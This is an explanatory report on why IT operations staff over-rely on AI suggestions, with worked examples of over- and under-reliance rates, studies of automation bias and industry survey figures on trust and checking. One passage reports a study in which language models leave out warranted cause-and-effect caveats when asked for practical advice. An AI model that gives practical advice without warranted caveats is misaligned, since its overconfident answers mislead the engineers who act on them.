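# Over-reliance on AI suggestions in IT operations: causes, survey evidence and ways to check

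## What counts as relying too much on an AI suggestion in IT operations

IT operations staff keep an organisation's computer systems running. They help colleagues whose laptops will not connect, monitor networks, repair failed services and watch for attackers. They now get advice from generative AI, which is software that writes text and code in response to a request or an alert. It may suggest the likely cause of an outage, write a command to fix it, or summarise a long support ticket. Some of this advice is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting an incorrect AI suggestion, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one.

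### The work and what AI tools supply

A service desk takes requests and complaints, records each as a ticket, and solves it or passes it to a specialist team. AI tools there summarise a ticket's history, propose a priority and draft a reply. Network operations staff look after links, routers and firewalls, and a tool may suggest a configuration change, such as a new firewall rule. Site reliability engineers (SREs) keep software services running and take turns being on call for alerts at any hour. They usually want a tool to suggest a likely cause and a mitigation, meaning an action that stops the harm to users even if the underlying fault remains. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches for and responds to attacks, and its tools typically suggest a verdict on whether an alert is an attack or harmless.

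Malesevic and Heiser, in *AI in SRE*, list Google's AI agents (systems that carry out steps themselves) that follow an incident's chat rooms and documents, summarize them, write handoff notes for the next engineer and draft the postmortem, the written account of what failed. A longer Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, *AI in SRE*, describes an "incident hypothesis", a single lead on the probable cause. The software assembles it from logs, monitoring data and similar past incidents, and includes steps for verifying it. In Google's internal comparison, this hypothesis alone cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a research survey by Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), covers tools that write commands, including one that recommends the next diagnostic query for an engineer to run and another that generates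 playbooks, scripts that configure servers.

### From suggesting to acting

The same tools increasingly carry out their own suggestions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues divide this automation into five levels. At the lowest level, people do everything. At the next, software investigates, and a person decides and acts. At the middle level, the software makes the change only after a person approves it. At the fourth, it acts alone in well-defined situations, and at the highest it handles a whole incident, trying a second fix if the first fails. Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds first to alerts, works at two of these levels. It needs an engineer's approval for critical operations and acts alone on minor incidents.

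Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has moved the same way. It made its DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March 2026, after a preview that began in December 2025. The agent starts investigating when an alert arrives. According to AWS, the agent's mitigation plans include the fix, how to confirm it worked and how to undo it, along with instructions that another agent can carry out. In an Amazon advertising group, an average of 86% of tickets across nine teams received an automated root cause analysis (an account of what made a system fail). AWS reports that the group has begun experimenting with agents that use those analyses to ship fixes on their own.

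Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and classified each by what it did in its developers' evaluation. Fourteen only gave advice, and six investigated but could not change anything. Two changed the running system within set limits without fresh approval, and neither had a controlled comparison of outcomes in production. So most of these systems still have an approval step, where a person decides whether to act on the suggestion.

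When an agent acts alone, no one accepts or rejects its individual actions. Someone decided to rely on it earlier, when setting its permissions. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance broadly enough to include delegating to a system when the delegation is undesirable. Letting an agent restart services that it often misdiagnoses would count, though it would not appear in a log of accepted suggestions.

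### Over-reliance, under-reliance and trust

Over-reliance includes acting on a wrong suggestion. Suppose an AI tool attributes a shop's slow checkout page to the latest software release, and the SRE on call rolls the release back. The page stays slow because the real cause is an expired certificate at the payment provider. A network engineer who dismisses a correct suggestion that two ends of a link have mismatched settings, and spends two hours swapping cables instead, is under-relying on the tool.

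Ibrahim and colleagues stress that over-reliance is a behavior, because it is easy to confuse with trust, which is an attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. For example, an engineer who doubts an AI's diagnosis but approves the restart anyway has over-relied if the diagnosis is wrong, regardless of how much trust they later report in a survey.

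### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the other evidence warrants. For example, a SOC analyst shows this bias by closing an alert because an AI judged the account harmless, even though a log shows the account signing in from two continents within ten minutes. Automation bias is a disposition, whereas over-reliance is a single act, and either can occur without the other. Accepting a wrong diagnosis counts as over-reliance even if every log available at the time supported it and nobody weighed the evidence badly. Some over-reliance will therefore escape any reasonable check.

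The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to guide, defines automation bias in much the same way, as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In older studies of aviation and monitoring tasks, people using non-AI automation missed problems that the system failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. Researchers have since reported similar findings for AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. In one randomised experiment the report cites, 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI.

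The strength and duration of the bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable, so a figure from a labelling task does not carry over to a network team. Bengio and colleagues list remedies that include giving users an accurate idea of how well a system performs, making them think slowly before they accept a suggestion, and running "reliance drills", in which an employer periodically tests staff for over-reliance. They add that how useful these measures are depends heavily on context, and that forcing people to work without AI gives up some of its benefits.

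Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, commission and omission. Both are part of the standard definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes. A commission error is doing something wrong because the tool advised it. For example, a technician runs a command the tool suggested to free disk space, and it deletes audit logs that the team's documentation says to keep. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a tool picks out 12 of the night's 400 alerts, and a failed backup is not among them. The engineer, who used to open the backup log every morning, now reads only the alerts the tool picks out and misses the failure.

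In *Automation*, a 1990s report for NASA, Skitka measured both errors in one experiment. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft through 100 events, and half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka had the aid stay silent on six events and give a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, against 0.18 for those without it. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, an over-reliance rate of about 65%. Yet they responded correctly to more events overall, roughly 89 out of 100 against 84.

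That aid was 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in its instructions. AWS happens to report the same figure, from preview customers, for its DevOps Agent's accuracy in identifying root causes. The experiment involved students monitoring simple gauges, which is very different from engineers handling an outage, and the AWS figure is not a controlled measurement. Still, the experiment shows that users can follow most of a tool's mistakes even when the tool is nearly always right and improves results overall.

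### Counting the errors: 200 suggestions

The aim is to accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones, which takes some ability to tell them apart. Rejecting every suggestion would eliminate over-reliance, but it would also discard the correct ones. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns of dangerous prescriptions, found that correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. A prescriber who ignored the software would avoid the increase in errors but lose the reduction.

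Suppose an engineer receives 200 suggestions over a few months, and the team later works out which were right.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Wrong suggestions | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 174 | 26 | 200 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong suggestions the engineer accepted, here 24 of 40, or 60%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right suggestions the engineer rejected, here 10 of 160, or about 6%. The overall acceptance rate, 174 of 200 or 87%, still looks healthy for a tool that is right 80% of the time.

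The 87% acceptance rate doesn't measure any of this. Another engineer could reach the same rate by accepting all 160 right suggestions and 14 of the wrong ones, with over-reliance at 35% and under-reliance at zero. A third could reach it by accepting all 40 wrong suggestions and 134 of the right ones, with over-reliance at 100% and under-reliance at about 16%. Even when the team knows that 160 suggestions were right, it can work out from the 174 acceptances only that the number of wrong suggestions accepted was 14 higher than the number of right ones rejected. To calculate either rate, someone has to find out which of the accepted suggestions were wrong.

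The measured rate of over-reliance also depends on the denominator. Those 24 accepted errors are 12% of all suggestions, 14% of accepted suggestions and 60% of wrong suggestions. Only the last figure measures how the engineer behaves when the tool is wrong. The 14% depends on both the engineer's judgement and the tool's accuracy, so it would fall if the tool improved, even if the engineer still accepted 60% of its mistakes.

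The engineer's judgement does add something. If accepting a right suggestion and rejecting a wrong one both count as good decisions, the engineer makes 166 good decisions out of 200. Approving everything would give 160, six fewer, and rejecting everything would give 40. This count treats all errors as equal, but a needless database restart at midday may do far more harm than ignoring a good suggestion.

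People who review AI advice can do worse than if they accepted all of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% and wrong advice in 9.7%. An override was therefore more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to remove one, and participants would have done better by always following the AI. These figures imply that they followed wrong advice about 61% of the time (over-reliance) and rejected correct advice about 28% of the time (under-reliance).

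Mishra and colleagues also showed one group only the AI's overall verdict, and gave another group the verdict plus separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. The second group accepted the AI's advice more often. Its under-reliance rate was lower (23% against 32%) and its over-reliance rate was higher (65% against 56%), though differences in how people handled wrong advice were not statistically significant across all the groups. The second group was also more accurate overall (66.9% against 61.8%), but showed no sign of being better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When a tool is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will tend to raise their accuracy.

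Published over-reliance rates need to be compared with care because researchers count in different ways. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used what they call the traditional view, which counts every accepted wrong suggestion, as in the table. Another ten counted only the cases in which the person's first answer was right and the AI's advice wrong, or the reverse. On that view, an engineer who had already reached the same wrong diagnosis alone did not over-rely by accepting it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports an over-reliance rate of only 1.7%, below its 3.9% for under-reliance, but the 1.7% is a share of the occasions on which people started out right. If the engineer in the example had started with the right answer on 100 of the 200 tasks and had given it up for a wrong suggestion 12 times, this method would give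 12% where the table gives 60%. This method also requires a record of what the engineer thought before seeing the suggestion, which a tool that logs only clicks on "approve" does not keep.

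## How operations staff stop checking

The usual explanation for why people stop checking automated advice concerns attention and goes back to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010). Researchers had mostly studied automation bias separately from complacency, which is watching an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants. The paper reviewed studies of both, in fields such as aviation and medicine, and proposed one model to explain them. It found complacency when people had several tasks at once and manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. An SRE faces the same competition during an outage. The engineer may be writing an update for customers, answering a manager and watching an error graph, and the AI tool's diagnosis is the one item that seems to need no further work.

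Much of the evidence on operations staff comes from interviews. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. A few admitted that they did not always verify a language model's output. Most interviewees attributed over-reliance to human factors, including habit, time pressure, fatigue, persuasive explanations and a weaker sense of personal responsibility.

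Five of the six causes below come up in these interviews in some form. The sixth, anchoring on the first explanation offered, comes from research on other kinds of judgement. The interviews are self-reports, and nobody measured how often these practitioners checked anything. Thurner and colleagues warn that interviewees may have overstated how thoroughly they validate AI output.

### A run of correct suggestions

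Checking seems less worthwhile when it rarely finds an error. Suppose each check takes five minutes. If the tool is wrong one time in five, an engineer who checks everything spends about 25 minutes for each error found. If it is wrong one time in fifty, finding each error takes more than four hours, nearly all of it spent confirming correct suggestions. Checking starts to look like a waste of time, and skipping a check without causing a problem makes the next one easier to skip.

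A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues how staff might stop reviewing a language model's output. People find that the model works in daily life, then that it works in security operations too. At some point they skip the review because that is easier, and then they skip it "again and again". Thurner and colleagues class this as something the manager expected rather than something the manager had seen.

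An engineer's own run of successes with a tool is also weaker evidence of its reliability than it seems. A tool that is wrong one time in ten will get twenty suggestions in a row right about 12% of the time. If fifty engineers start using it, about six will see no errors in their first twenty suggestions. Once an engineer stops checking, the tool's record may stay perfect only because nobody is finding the errors.

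So a more accurate tool can lead a team to accept more wrong suggestions. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them wrong, and the team catches 70 of those and accepts 30. A new version makes 50 mistakes, but the team has come to trust it and catches 10. The over-reliance rate has risen from 30% to 80%, and the team now accepts 40 wrong suggestions, up from 30. It would have had to catch 20 of the 50 to keep that number at 30. These figures are invented, but Skitka's flight simulation shows that over-reliance on a highly reliable aid can reach roughly that level.

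### CyberAlly: trust or complacency?

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes analysts who relaxed their checks as a tool proved reliable. The tool, CyberAlly, is an assistant that the researchers fine-tuned from OpenAI's GPT models. Defenders used it to sort alerts, pull together logs and propose responses in wargames on a simulated port, where attackers tried to falsify depth-sensor readings, tamper with an iron ore conveyor belt and disrupt autonomous trains.

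At first the analysts verified everything CyberAlly flagged. Later they intervened only when necessary, and by the final scenario it was handling most routine work by itself. Mohsin and colleagues report that false positives fell from 70% to 35% and that investigations that had taken three hours took one.

Mohsin and colleagues regard this as justified trust in the tool, and some evidence supports this view. The analysts relaxed their checks on routine work, such as sorting phishing emails, but kept critical responses under human supervision. They also reversed some unintended blocks by CyberAlly, so they were still checking some of its actions.

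But complacent analysts would have left much the same record, with fewer interventions, faster ticket handling and growing confidence in the tool. Checking for complacency requires comparing how many wrong outputs analysts accepted early on with how many they accepted later. The case study doesn't report this comparison. Mohsin and colleagues call misclassifications rare, but analysts who check less will also find fewer of them.

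The drop in false positives doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't count missed attacks. CyberAlly archived the alerts it classed as benign, and analysts who no longer read the archive would have missed any real attack in it, which is an omission error. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that the worry in SOCs had moved "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks".

A wargame is a good place to look for such misses because the attackers know what they did and when. Comparing their record with the archive would show how many attacks CyberAlly had filed as harmless. Without that count, the analysts' trust looks reasonable but remains untested. Even a good result would apply only partly to a live SOC, where attacks are less predictable and no one provides a list of them afterwards.

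### Confidence and critical thinking in 319 workers

Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University found a related pattern outside operations. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), they surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described tasks they had done with it and said, for each task, whether they had thought critically and how confident they were that the AI could do it.

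Survey participants reported critical thinking in 555 of 936 tasks, or 59%. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. If the chance was 60% at one confidence level, it would be about 43% one point higher. People who were more confident in their own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the AI's output, were more likely to report critical thinking. General trust in generative AI had no significant link to critical thinking once the researchers accounted for confidence about the particular task.

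Lee and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves that confidence makes people stop thinking. The effect could run the other way, because people who don't check the AI's work don't find its mistakes and so stay confident. Easy tasks could also explain both the confidence and the lack of thought, since the AI does them well and they need little thought. Lee and colleagues accounted for the broad type of task but not for its difficulty.

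The survey also relied on participants to rate both their own confidence and their own thinking from memory, and some confused spending less effort with thinking less critically. The researchers did not test whether the AI's output was right, so the survey does not measure over-reliance. Fewer than one in five participants worked in computing or mathematical jobs, and the survey did not single out operations staff.

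The participants' own explanations offer some support for the idea that confidence comes first. In written answers, 83 of the 319 said that trusting or relying on the AI kept them from thinking critically. People are sometimes wrong about why they did something, but these answers are more direct evidence than the correlation.

### Fluent explanations

People often judge how much work went into an answer by how well someone explains it. This is a fair guide among colleagues, because an engineer who can describe how a memory leak led to a crash has probably looked at the memory graph. But a language model can write the same explanation whether or not the graph supports it.

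The risk is greatest on unfamiliar equipment, where help is also most welcome. A security tester whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed had to read a log from a Cisco wireless controller without knowing the device or the log's structure. The tester gave a language model the device's documentation and then the log, and found the result very useful. The model's explanation may well have been right, but someone in that position can judge whether an explanation is coherent much more easily than whether it matches the log.

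Practitioners in the study disagreed about whether explanations help. Many wanted a tool to give its reasoning and sources so they could check its conclusions. One engineer had found that a model can give sound reasoning for a wrong answer, and an analyst cautioned that its citations are not always reliable. Some argued that only experts can reliably spot the errors, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that these tools help junior staff most. In Lee and colleagues' study, 58 of 319 participants reported trouble inspecting AI responses, for example because they did not know the subject well enough.

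Explanations are even more persuasive when they leave out caveats. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four 2026 models business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data could not show that one caused the other. When Okumura framed the question academically, the models included an appropriate warning about cause and effect in 91.7% to 100% of answers, depending on the model. When Okumura asked for practical advice on the same figures, they included it in only 6.7% to 18.3%. A short follow-up asking the model to reconsider the causal question brought the warning back in 71.4% to 100% of cases.

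During an outage, engineers nearly always ask for practical advice. "Errors rose after the release, what should I do?" has the same form as Okumura's practical questions, and a model may confidently recommend a rollback while giving little indication of how strong the evidence is. Okumura tested models on business data and no staff took part, so the experiment did not measure how often engineers are misled this way. But it gives engineers a reason not to treat a lack of caveats as a sign of certainty.

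### No time to check

Checking a diagnosis during an outage can visibly delay the fix, while the mistake it might prevent is only a possibility. If an engineer spends ten minutes confirming a diagnosis that was correct, the outage may last ten minutes longer, and the delay will show in the incident timeline. An engineer who applies the same fix immediately looks better until a diagnosis is wrong.

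SOC analysts are under pressure to skip checks because they receive more alerts than they can review. Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Checking every alert for two minutes would take about 149 hours a day, or nearly nineteen eight-hour shifts. Analysts can't follow an instruction to "always verify" at that volume, so they have to choose which alerts to check, and skipping those an AI has labelled "harmless" is an easy way to choose.

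Practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that time pressure and heavy workloads lead analysts to accept AI output as a shortcut, and that tired analysts are less able to evaluate it. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about competing tasks. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 44 of the 319 participants cited lack of time as a barrier to critical thinking. One of them, a sales representative with a daily quota, used AI to save time and had little time to think about the result.

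AI tools can also add to the workload they are meant to reduce. In Computer Weekly's *IT workers say AI is making their jobs more demanding*, Cullen Childress, chief product officer at the IT software company SolarWinds, warns that without proper planning AI brings more reviews and sanity checks to teams that have no capacity for them. SolarWinds has an interest in the subject because it sells to these teams, but the point is hard to dispute. If a tool halves the time to write a change and nobody sets aside time to review it, staff have to take that time from other work.

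Skipping the check doesn't always save time. In *Human Factors in the Age of AI Ops*, a conference talk for reliability engineers, Redick (2026) recalls many occasions when teams wasted minutes during outages chasing false positives. This lost time is easy to forget when a check seems too slow. The evidence is one practitioner's recollection, with no count.

### The first cause named

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears, even after other information arrives. In an outage, people choose which logs to open and what to look for in them based on the first cause suggested. That suggestion now often comes from an AI tool, such as those from AWS and Google, and it may arrive before the engineer on call has formed a view.

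In the earlier example of the slow checkout page, the tool gives the latest release as the cause, but the real cause is an expired certificate at the payment provider. The engineer opens the list of code changes first. Most releases contain something that could look suspicious, and this one includes a change to the payment module. The logs show payment requests failing, which seems to confirm the tool's diagnosis.

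But payment requests would also fail with an expired certificate. A sign that is equally likely under both explanations is no reason to prefer one. The engineer has looked at real evidence but still hasn't checked the diagnosis against the main alternative. This can happen even when the engineer has plenty of time to check.

There is little evidence about anchoring in operations work. Thurner and colleagues do not list it among their human factors. The teams that Redick watched chasing false positives may have been anchored, or they may simply have had bad alerts. It is reasonable to expect engineers to anchor as other people do, but none of this testimony shows how strongly an AI's first suggestion influences them, or for how long.

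### Everyone assumes someone else has checked

Suppose an AI tool drafts a firewall change. An engineer skims it and submits it, expecting the approver to read it. The approver sees a trusted engineer's name and assumes that the engineer has tested the change. A colleague who would once have asked about an odd port number sees that two people have signed off and says nothing. The change is now on record as approved, though nobody has read the rule closely.

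Adding reviewers can make this worse. If three people each independently catch 70% of errors, together they catch about 97%. If each relaxes because of the others and catches only 30%, together they catch about 66%, which is less than one careful reviewer would catch alone. They will do even worse if all three rely on the same AI summary of the change, because an error in the summary misleads all of them.

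Some of Lee and colleagues' participants said they left the checking to others. Eleven of the 319 said critical thinking was not part of their job, including a marketing writer whose colleagues verified and rewrote the text. This division of labour can be sensible, but it fails when the colleagues believe the writer has already verified the facts and their own job is only to polish the style.

SOC practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI system. One security chief asked who would answer for a model's mistake, and named the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief and the vendor as candidates. Each of the four can reasonably expect another to have checked. These are practitioners' impressions of accountability, so the claim that an AI suggestion makes operations colleagues check each other less remains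 an inference.

### Pressure to adopt

The last cause is pressure from outside the team. Many of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed felt economic pressure to bring language models into their SOCs. An engineer at a large SOC provider called the pressure immense and said there was no turning back. Others argued that attackers already use these models and that defenders have to keep up. Security chiefs also said the number of alerts makes automation essential.

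Pressure to adopt a tool can lead staff to stop checking it if targets and staffing leave them too little time, even when no manager tells them to skip checks. Suppose a company that runs SOCs for other firms promises to respond to alerts within fifteen minutes because a competitor has promised the same. It will miss that target if its analysts investigate every alert instead of accepting the AI's verdicts.

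Managers may also consider their teams more prepared for AI than the technical staff do. In the SolarWinds survey reported by Computer Weekly, nearly half of top executives said their IT teams were prepared for AI, against 13% of technical contributors. The survey cannot establish which group is right, but an executive who thinks the team is ready is less likely to pay for the review time that technical staff think they need.

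Thurner and colleagues worry that SOCs will adopt language models before adequate safeguards are in place, and their interviews give some support for this concern. Almost all participants brought up retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model draws on an organisation's own documents before answering. Many saw it as a way to reduce errors, but only one mentioned using it. The interviews do not compare SOCs under heavy and light pressure, so they cannot show whether pressure made anyone check less.

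## What surveys of IT staff report about trust, errors and checking

Since late 2025, research firms and software companies have asked thousands of IT staff whether they trust AI suggestions, how often the suggestions are wrong, who checks them, and which decisions should stay with people. Most of the sponsors sell AI or monitoring tools to IT staff. The answers indicate how confident staff feel and how much checking they believe takes place. They do not show how often staff over-rely on AI, because none of the surveys tested whether respondents had accepted wrong suggestions.

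### How much staff trust the AI

In two surveys of network staff, about three in ten reported complete trust in AI. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm, ran one of them in November 2025. It surveyed 458 IT professionals in North America and Europe who work directly with their company's network management tools. EMA asked how far they trusted the insights and information from the AI their organisation uses to manage networks. *AI-Driven NetOps* (McGillicuddy, 2026) reports that 31% trusted them completely and 64% somewhat. Only about 4% distrusted them at all.

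Broadcom, which sells network monitoring software, sponsored the other survey, Dimensional Research's *The State of Network Operations, 2026* (2025). The 857 respondents had IT and networking duties, and nearly all worked at companies with 5,000 or more employees. Asked how much their operations team trusts AI-based functions for network operations, 29% reported complete trust, 53% partial trust, 17% "low trust" and 1% "no trust at all".

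Doubters made up 18% of respondents in the Broadcom survey and 4% in the EMA survey, and experience with AI may explain part of the difference. In the EMA sample, 59% said their organisation already used AI features from its network vendors in daily operations. In the Broadcom survey, only 23% had an AI-enabled tool for observing the network in production. Many of the others were therefore judging tools their team had not yet used, and had not seen a run of correct suggestions that might have earned their trust. The answer options also differed, and respondents may choose "low trust" more readily than "somewhat distrust".

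Trust was higher among the most advanced AI users in a survey by Ivanti, which sells software for managing devices and support tickets. Ivanti surveyed 1,500 IT and cybersecurity professionals in six countries in February and March 2026, all at organisations with at least 500 employees. Respondents picked one of five descriptions of their own AI use, and the most advanced group build AI-driven workflows or use agents that operate independently. *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (Ivanti, 2026) reports that 49% of this group said they fully trust AI outputs that influence IT decisions. This does not conflict with EMA's 31%, which is for a whole sample.

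Experience with AI may have built that trust, or people who already trusted AI may have given it the most work. When Ivanti (2026) announced the survey findings, its vice president Tony Miller gave the first explanation, saying that trust inside the company had grown alongside results as it used AI more. McGillicuddy similarly found that where trust was high, staff used AI more from day to day and their organisations reported more success with it. Separating the two explanations would require following the same people over time, which neither survey did.

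EMA also asked network staff what vendors could do to earn trust. The most common answer, at 56%, was openness about lessons learned and mistakes. Half wanted each insight to name the systems or logs behind it, and 45% wanted access to the relevant data to confirm insights by hand. Slightly fewer (41%) asked for explanations in ordinary language than for either of these ways to check an insight.

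### Whether they can tell how reliable it is

Far more people say they trust an AI system than are confident they can judge its reliability. The monitoring company Catchpoint surveys reliability engineers and their managers every year. In its *SRE Report* (2026), only 13% of respondents said they were very or extremely confident in their ability to assess and monitor the reliability of AI and machine-learning components in their systems. Those components could include AI features that customers use as well as assistants that diagnose outages, so the 13% doesn't refer only to operations tools.

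EMA's respondents were more confident, though still divided. About 39% were completely confident in their organisation's ability to evaluate AI products for network management, while 27% named a limited ability to audit or verify AI outcomes as a technical obstacle. The most common evaluation method, reported by 48%, was to monitor the products' accuracy continuously in production and feed the results back. Consulting industry analysts was a close second.

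Data quality is part of the problem. Only 44% of EMA's respondents were very confident that their network data was good enough to support AI, and those who were less confident tended to trust the AI's insights less. A network tools architect at a large retailer told EMA that the company had more than 200,000 duplicate IP addresses and lacked a good inventory of which devices should be online. An AI tool using that inventory could report a fault on a device removed last year, and an engineer who checked the suggestion against the same inventory would not catch the error.

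### How often staff see mistakes

EMA asked respondents how often the AI they use for network management gives false or mistaken insights and recommendations. About 17% answered "very often" and 30% "somewhat often", which add up to the 47% that McGillicuddy reports. Another 29% said "somewhat rarely" and 24% "very rarely". Respondents decided for themselves what counted as often, so an engineer who finds two wrong suggestions among fifty a day might call that often, while a colleague who sees one wrong suggestion a month might call it rare.

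Ivanti asked more narrowly whether respondents had personally seen AI produce hallucinations (fluent but false or invented output) with potential operational impact, and 68% of the 1,500 IT professionals had. Ivanti reports that 52% said their team caught the errors before they caused problems, and that 16% did not catch them in time. These add up to 68%, which suggests that both are shares of all respondents, but Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* describes the 52% as a share of those who had seen a hallucination.

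The 68% is the share of people who have ever had the experience, so it could be that high even if the tools are fairly reliable. If an engineer receives ten suggestions a week, about 500 a year, and one in 200 contains a serious hallucination, the engineer has roughly a 92% chance of receiving at least one such hallucination within the year. EMA's question comes closer to measuring frequency, but its respondents counted every kind of mistaken insight, including harmless ones.

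Both figures also leave out the mistakes nobody noticed, and teams that check less notice fewer. This may help explain why EMA found that respondents whose organisations had succeeded with AI were nearly as likely to report frequent errors as infrequent ones. McGillicuddy suggests that the most successful organisations may be good at detecting the AI's mistakes and learning from them. This is plausible, but EMA did not count how many mistakes each organisation caught.

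Only about 4% of EMA's respondents withheld trust from AI, so at least nine in ten of those who saw frequent mistakes must still have trusted it at least somewhat. Network engineering teams were especially aware of mistakes but were more likely to trust AI than their colleagues in architecture and cybersecurity were. One interviewee, a network tools architect at a large retailer, said AI was "just constantly failing" but used it every day and had the patience to send another prompt.

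An engineer in that position may have learned which of the tool's answers to believe. Someone who knows that it reads error logs well but confuses similar router models can sensibly trust what it says about logs and check what it says about routers. But an engineer who has merely grown used to errors would give the same two responses to EMA's survey.

### How much checking takes place

SolarWinds' annual survey, published in April 2026, covered 1,048 IT professionals in operations, service management, security, engineering and leadership, according to Network World's *AI shifts IT roles from operator to orchestrator* (2026). SolarWinds' *Operator to Orchestrator* (2026) reports that 71% said the need to double-check AI outputs caused friction in their work, and 62% said the same of difficulty trusting recommendations. Many of the same people also saw benefits, with 65% citing less manual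 effort and 61% faster root cause analysis.

The 71% figure measures how many find double-checking a burden, so it does not show how many actually do it. An engineer who finds it tiresome may still check every time or may have given up. Sai, SolarWinds' chief technology officer, restates the result in *Empowering the Human Side of the Autonomous IT Age* as a need to double-check every AI output, which is a stronger claim. Sai also warns that excessive scepticism can stall progress. Some of this checking may be unnecessary, but nearly half of EMA's respondents see mistakes often, so a good deal of it is probably worth doing.

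In SolarWinds' survey, 47% of respondents said AI had added evaluating and validating its outputs to their responsibilities. Catchpoint found signs of the same extra work in its figures on toil, the repetitive manual work of keeping a service running. Median toil rose from 20% of respondents' work to 34% in a year, according to its 2026 survey. Asked about AI's effect on toil, 49% said AI had reduced it, 35% saw no change and 16% said AI had increased it. According to Catchpoint, AI reduces some repetitive tasks, but engineers then have to review suggestions, adjust prompts and confirm that automated actions were correct.

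In November and December 2025, the research company Y2 surveyed 919 senior leaders and decision makers about AI agents for Dynatrace, another monitoring company. All were involved in or responsible for developing and deploying agents at companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. The headline figure in Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) is that people currently verify 69% of agents' decisions, but the report also presents the 69% as a share of respondents. It covers agents in customer service, sales and other functions as well as IT operations.

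When Dynatrace asked these leaders how their organisations validate agents' work, 50% named data quality checks, 47% named human review of outputs, and 41% named monitoring outputs for drift or anomalies. Only 27% named recording comprehensive logs and traces. Without such records, a reviewer may see that an agent restarted a database but be unable to find out why.

Staff may not check AI output even when a rule requires it. Ivanti found that 65% of IT professionals worked in organisations with a process for reviewing AI risks, and 58% in organisations with a policy on acceptable use. But at companies with AI policies, only 24% of employees said that people follow them very consistently in daily work. While 85% of IT professionals said that every AI agent and workflow in their IT organisation had a named owner, 42% said that accountability was clear. Practitioners interviewed by Thurner and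 colleagues also described uncertainty about who would answer for a model's mistake.

Ivanti reports that 42% of organisational leaders keep their use of AI secret, compared with 23% of other employees. These figures are not specific to operations work, but if an operations engineer does not mention that a script came from a chatbot, the colleague reviewing it may not think to check for invented command options.

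People did not investigate every alert before AI arrived. Cisco, which makes network equipment, surveyed 1,396 people about network operations. Its preview, *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026), reports that a typical organisation receives about 4,100 alerts a day, roughly half of them about the network. One practitioner can close about 21 a day, and a typical network team has 5 to 15 people. Organisations close 46% of alerts without investigating them. An AI tool that sorts the alerts changes which ones people look at.

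### Which decisions people want to keep

Riverbed, which sells network monitoring tools, published its survey in October 2026. It covered 1,200 business decision-makers, IT leaders and technical specialists in seven countries (Lagonsin, 2026, *Australian firms see AI IT gains but still demand oversight*). Of those surveyed, 77% said their organisation hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without a person's approval (Pogorelec, 2026, *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*). In Australia, 84% said so, even though 93% of respondents there said AI in IT operations was meeting or exceeding its return-on-investment targets.

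Despite this hesitation, nine in ten of Riverbed's respondents want to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years. Pogorelec explains that most still want people to oversee the key decisions and actions, with AI proposing workflows. Only 41% said their IT environment was prepared for autonomous operations, and 51% said they lacked enough oversight of their AI agents' performance and reliability. An organisation that cannot tell whether an agent is performing well has a good reason to keep an approval step.

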